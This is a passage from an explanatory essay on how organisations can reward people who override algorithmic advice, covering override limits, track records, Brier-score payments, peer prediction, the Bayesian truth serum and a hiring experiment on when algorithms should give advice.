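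The bank must also know how the officer's overrides turn out. It can see whether a borrower repays when she lends against the system's advice, but not whether a borrower she refused against that advice would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. She can therefore earn the right to override the system's refusals more easily than the right to override its approvals. If accountability for outcomes makes her anxious about her record, she may override only in easy cases, and the bank will learn little about how she handles hard ones.

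Nobody makes 150 decisions like Petrov's, so for rare, high-stakes decisions an organisation could combine the records of everyone in the same job. Fifty people with three overrides each also provide 150. The combined record tests whether people in that job should have the right to override, but not whether any one of them has good judgement.

Drills can provide more cases per person, but they contain only the cues their designers thought of. They would be a poor test of an operator who notices an unfamiliar smell that nobody has written down.

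An organisation that cannot check the reasons for an override may have to base the right to override on the consequences of a mistake. If stopping a chemical process is safe and cheap, a plant can let any experienced operator stop it on a hunch and still forbid anyone to restart it on a hunch.

### Payment for honest probabilities

Counting successes doesn't measure how sure the person was. A loan officer who thinks a borrower has a 30% chance of default has useful information even if she expects him to repay. The bank could ask for that estimate and pay her according to its accuracy, without asking how she arrived at it.

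The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is a standard way to measure accuracy. For a single forecast it is

(*r* − *y*)²,

where *r* is the probability the person reports and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For several forecasts it is the average, and lower scores are better.

Suppose the officer really believes that the chance of default is 30%. The table shows the score she should expect from different reports.

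| Reported chance | Score if he defaults | Score if he repays | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

She does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes the probability is *p*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. Many plausible rules do not have it. If the bank used the plain difference between *r* and *y* without squaring it, she would do best to report 0%.

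The bank can also pay her for how much she improves on the system. If the system puts this borrower's risk at 10%, she expects it to score 0.25 and herself to score 0.21, so she expects to earn something by reporting what she knows. An officer with nothing to add does best by repeating the system's figure, which earns nothing. The payment gives her a reason to keep visiting borrowers.

This design does not need 150 cases, because an honest forecast gives her the best expected score even if she makes only one. One score is very little evidence of how good she is, though. The design also does little to discourage small lies. Reporting 25% when she believes 30% worsens her expected score by only 0.0025, which may not deter her if the borrower is a friend.

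Selective labels also let her avoid a bad score by calling a doubtful applicant so risky that the bank refuses him. To discourage this, the bank could lend to a few such applicants, chosen at random, and score her forecasts of whether they repay.

### Payment when no outcome appears

Some judgements can never be scored against an outcome. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) includes cases where the person reporting controls the outcome. An admissions committee member who can veto an applicant can always make the result agree with her low rating. The same is true of an officer who can refuse a loan.

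Their method, peer prediction, compares her report with someone else's. Suppose two officers separately visit a bakery that is equally likely to be sound or shaky. Each gets a good impression of 85% of sound businesses and 45% of shaky ones, the probabilities in Miller and colleagues' own example. Good impressions are so common that even if one officer gets a bad impression, there is a 54% chance that her colleague got a good one. If the bank paid them for agreeing, she would do better to say that her impression was good.

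The bank instead turns her report into a forecast of her colleague's. It forecasts a 54% chance that the colleague will report a good impression if she reports a bad one, and a 71% chance if she reports a good one. It then gives her the Brier score for that forecast. After a bad impression, she can expect a score of about 0.25 if she is honest and 0.28 if she lies. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to trust the bank's probabilities.

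Miller and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, honesty is each person's best choice if the others are honest. But the officers could also agree to always report a good impression. The bank would then forecast 71% every time and the colleague's report would always match, giving a score of about 0.08, much better than honest officers can expect. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes the general weakness that uninformative answers can score at least as well as true ones.

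The economist Drazen Prelec published a method in 2004 that does not require the organisation to know the probabilities in advance. His Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Part of the reward is for accurate predictions. The rest depends on whether someone's answer is "surprisingly common", and equals

log(actual share giving that answer / predicted share),

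where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions.

Suppose a hospital asks 100 nurses whether a ward manager treats staff fairly. Forty say no, but on average the nurses predicted that only 25% would. Using natural logarithms, those 40 each score log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and the other 60 each score log(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. A nurse who thinks the manager is unfair tends to take her own experience as evidence of what others have seen. She therefore expects more people to agree with her than her colleagues predict, and expects an honest answer to score well.

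*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested this by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, a third of which did not exist. The method heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the fake ones, and people whose pay depended on their scores answered more truthfully. Prelec and two colleagues later used the same idea to choose the best answer from a crowd. According to MIT News, picking the "surprisingly popular" answer reduced errors by 21.3% compared with a majority vote, on subjects including general knowledge and dermatologists' diagnoses.

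Both methods work poorly when only one person has the information. Suppose the baker has told just one officer that his partner is leaving. The news won't affect her colleague's impression, so she still expects the colleague to report a good one with the usual probability of 65%. Under peer prediction, her expected score would be about 0.241 for a bad report and 0.231 for a good one, where lower is better, so the payment slightly favours keeping the news to herself. *Theorist Toolbox* describes an AI-assisted attempt to reward honest grading that failed for a related reason, because the figure used to score each grader did not depend on what that grader had observed.

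The truth serum can be harsher. Imagine that only one nurse in 100 has seen the manager hide a complaint, and only she says he is unfair. If her colleagues predict on average that 3% will say so, she scores log(0.01/0.03), or about −1.1. Prelec proved his result for large groups. Jens Witkowski and David Parkes have since designed a version that works with as few as three people, but that doesn't help when only one person knows the fact.

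An organisation can sometimes create a second informed person, for example by sending another officer to talk to the baker, but this costs more.

Honest reports can also be inaccurate. If both officers distrust the baker because of his accent, peer prediction may reward each of them for honestly reporting a shared prejudice, and it would not reveal that the baker was a good borrower.

### Advice where people are unsure

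The designs described so far regulate the person. An organisation can also change when and how the system gives advice, so that people have less reason to follow it where they know better. McLaughlin and Spiess tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 people (*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, 2024).

Each participant made 25 hiring decisions. Participants knew which role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had data only on the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made perfect use of either the role or the personality type alone would have been right 76% of the time. McLaughlin and Spiess randomly assigned participants to receive different kinds of advice.

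| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Best choice across all applicants of that type | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| The same, but silent on two of the five types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Best choice across sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| The same, but silent on two of the five types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The most successful algorithm ignored engineers, because participants already knew to hire them. It sometimes recommended rejecting a type that included good engineers, but participants could usually see when to overrule it. Its advice was more useful for sales and communications, where participants were unsure. They overrode this algorithm more often than the conventional one but made better decisions with it, so an organisation that tries to minimise overrides might choose the worse system.

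Withholding advice helped with the conventional algorithm but made no statistically significant difference with the one designed for uncertain cases. The benefit seems to come mainly from giving advice when people need it. The participants had no reason to fear blame for overruling a recommendation, so withholding advice may matter more in workplaces where people do.

The participants also had a chart of all the applicants and an explanation of how their algorithm worked. The designers knew exactly what the participants knew, whereas a bank does not know what its officers notice about borrowers. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning from past decisions made without advice, and giving recommendations where those decisions tended to be wrong. This avoids the need to record anyone's private information. But it assumes that people follow advice more readily where they decide badly, and overconfident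 people may do the opposite.

### What each design needs

| Design | Visible outcomes | Many cases | Several informed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited overrides | Only to find the right limit | No | No |
| Track record | Yes | Yes, unless the person is very good | No |
| Payment by Brier score | Yes | No | No |
| Peer prediction | No | Enough past reports to estimate the probabilities | Yes |
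| Bayesian truth serum | No | No | Yes, preferably a large group |
| Advice where people are unsure | Yes | Yes, including decisions without advice | No |

An organisation can combine several of these. The vending-machine company sees sales every day, so it could start all its workers with two overrides per machine and raise the limit for those whose cuts turn out well. A hospital can have two nurses rate the same patient separately before either knows the outcome, then score both ratings against it.

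The case is harder when an officer wants to refuse a borrower because of something only she noticed. If the bank refuses him, it won't learn whether he would have repaid, and no colleague can confirm her impression. A limit is the only one of these designs the bank can use straight away. It could allow her two such refusals a month and occasionally lend to one of these borrowers anyway, chosen at random, to find out whether she was right.
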